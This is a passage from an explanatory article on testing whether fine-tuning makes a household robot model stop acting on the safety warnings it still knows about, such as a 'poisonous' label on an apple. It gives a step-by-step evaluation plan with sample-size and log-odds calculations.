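| More kitchens, more wordings | Little effect | Helps with new wordings | Little effect |
| Scenes in which fetching is wrong | Can teach the meaning again | Helps | Helps, if there are enough of them |

Two further remedies come after training. Harmon and colleagues had mixed results from averaging the trained model's weights with the starting model's. BINDIntent rewrites the instruction and leaves the model unchanged.

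### A test plan

A developer can find out which row matters by asking about the meaning and then watching the action, before and after training.

1. Write pairs of scenes that differ only in a label, such as an apple marked "poisonous" and one marked "organic". Include several hazards, from mild to deadly. Keep some of the warnings out of all training, including any rehearsal or counterexamples.

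2. Ask the starting model whether each apple is safe to eat. In a separate session, so that the question does not act as a reminder, ask it to fetch the apple from the same scene.

3. Record the model's probability of taking each apple, or estimate it from repeated attempts. Detecting a rise from 2% to 5% takes about 590 attempts with each model, for an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level.

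4. Repeat both tests at several points during training, and train more than once if possible. A single test can mislead even when the model stays the same. In Verma's experiments, the AIME scores of one model had a standard deviation of 7 points across four runs of the test.

5. For each scene, compare the final result with the best one during training, as Shen and colleagues did for maths problems. Ordinary RL raised their 8-billion-parameter model's average by 10.7 points, which hid an average drop of 17.5 points from each problem's best.

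6. Calculate the gap in log-odds between taking a good apple and taking a poisonous one, and read it together with the model's answers:

| Gap after training | Answer about the poisonous apple | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| As large as before, or larger | Right | Outweighed |
| Much smaller | Right | Unused |
| Much smaller | Wrong | Erased, or no longer accessible |

If the robot takes almost every apple, the developer needs to measure the gap using the model's probabilities or an earlier checkpoint, from when the robot still left some apples alone. If the model's answers are wrong, the brief retraining test described earlier can show whether it still has the knowledge.

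7. After applying a remedy, run the tests again with the warnings kept out of training. Include good apples, in case the robot now refuses everything.
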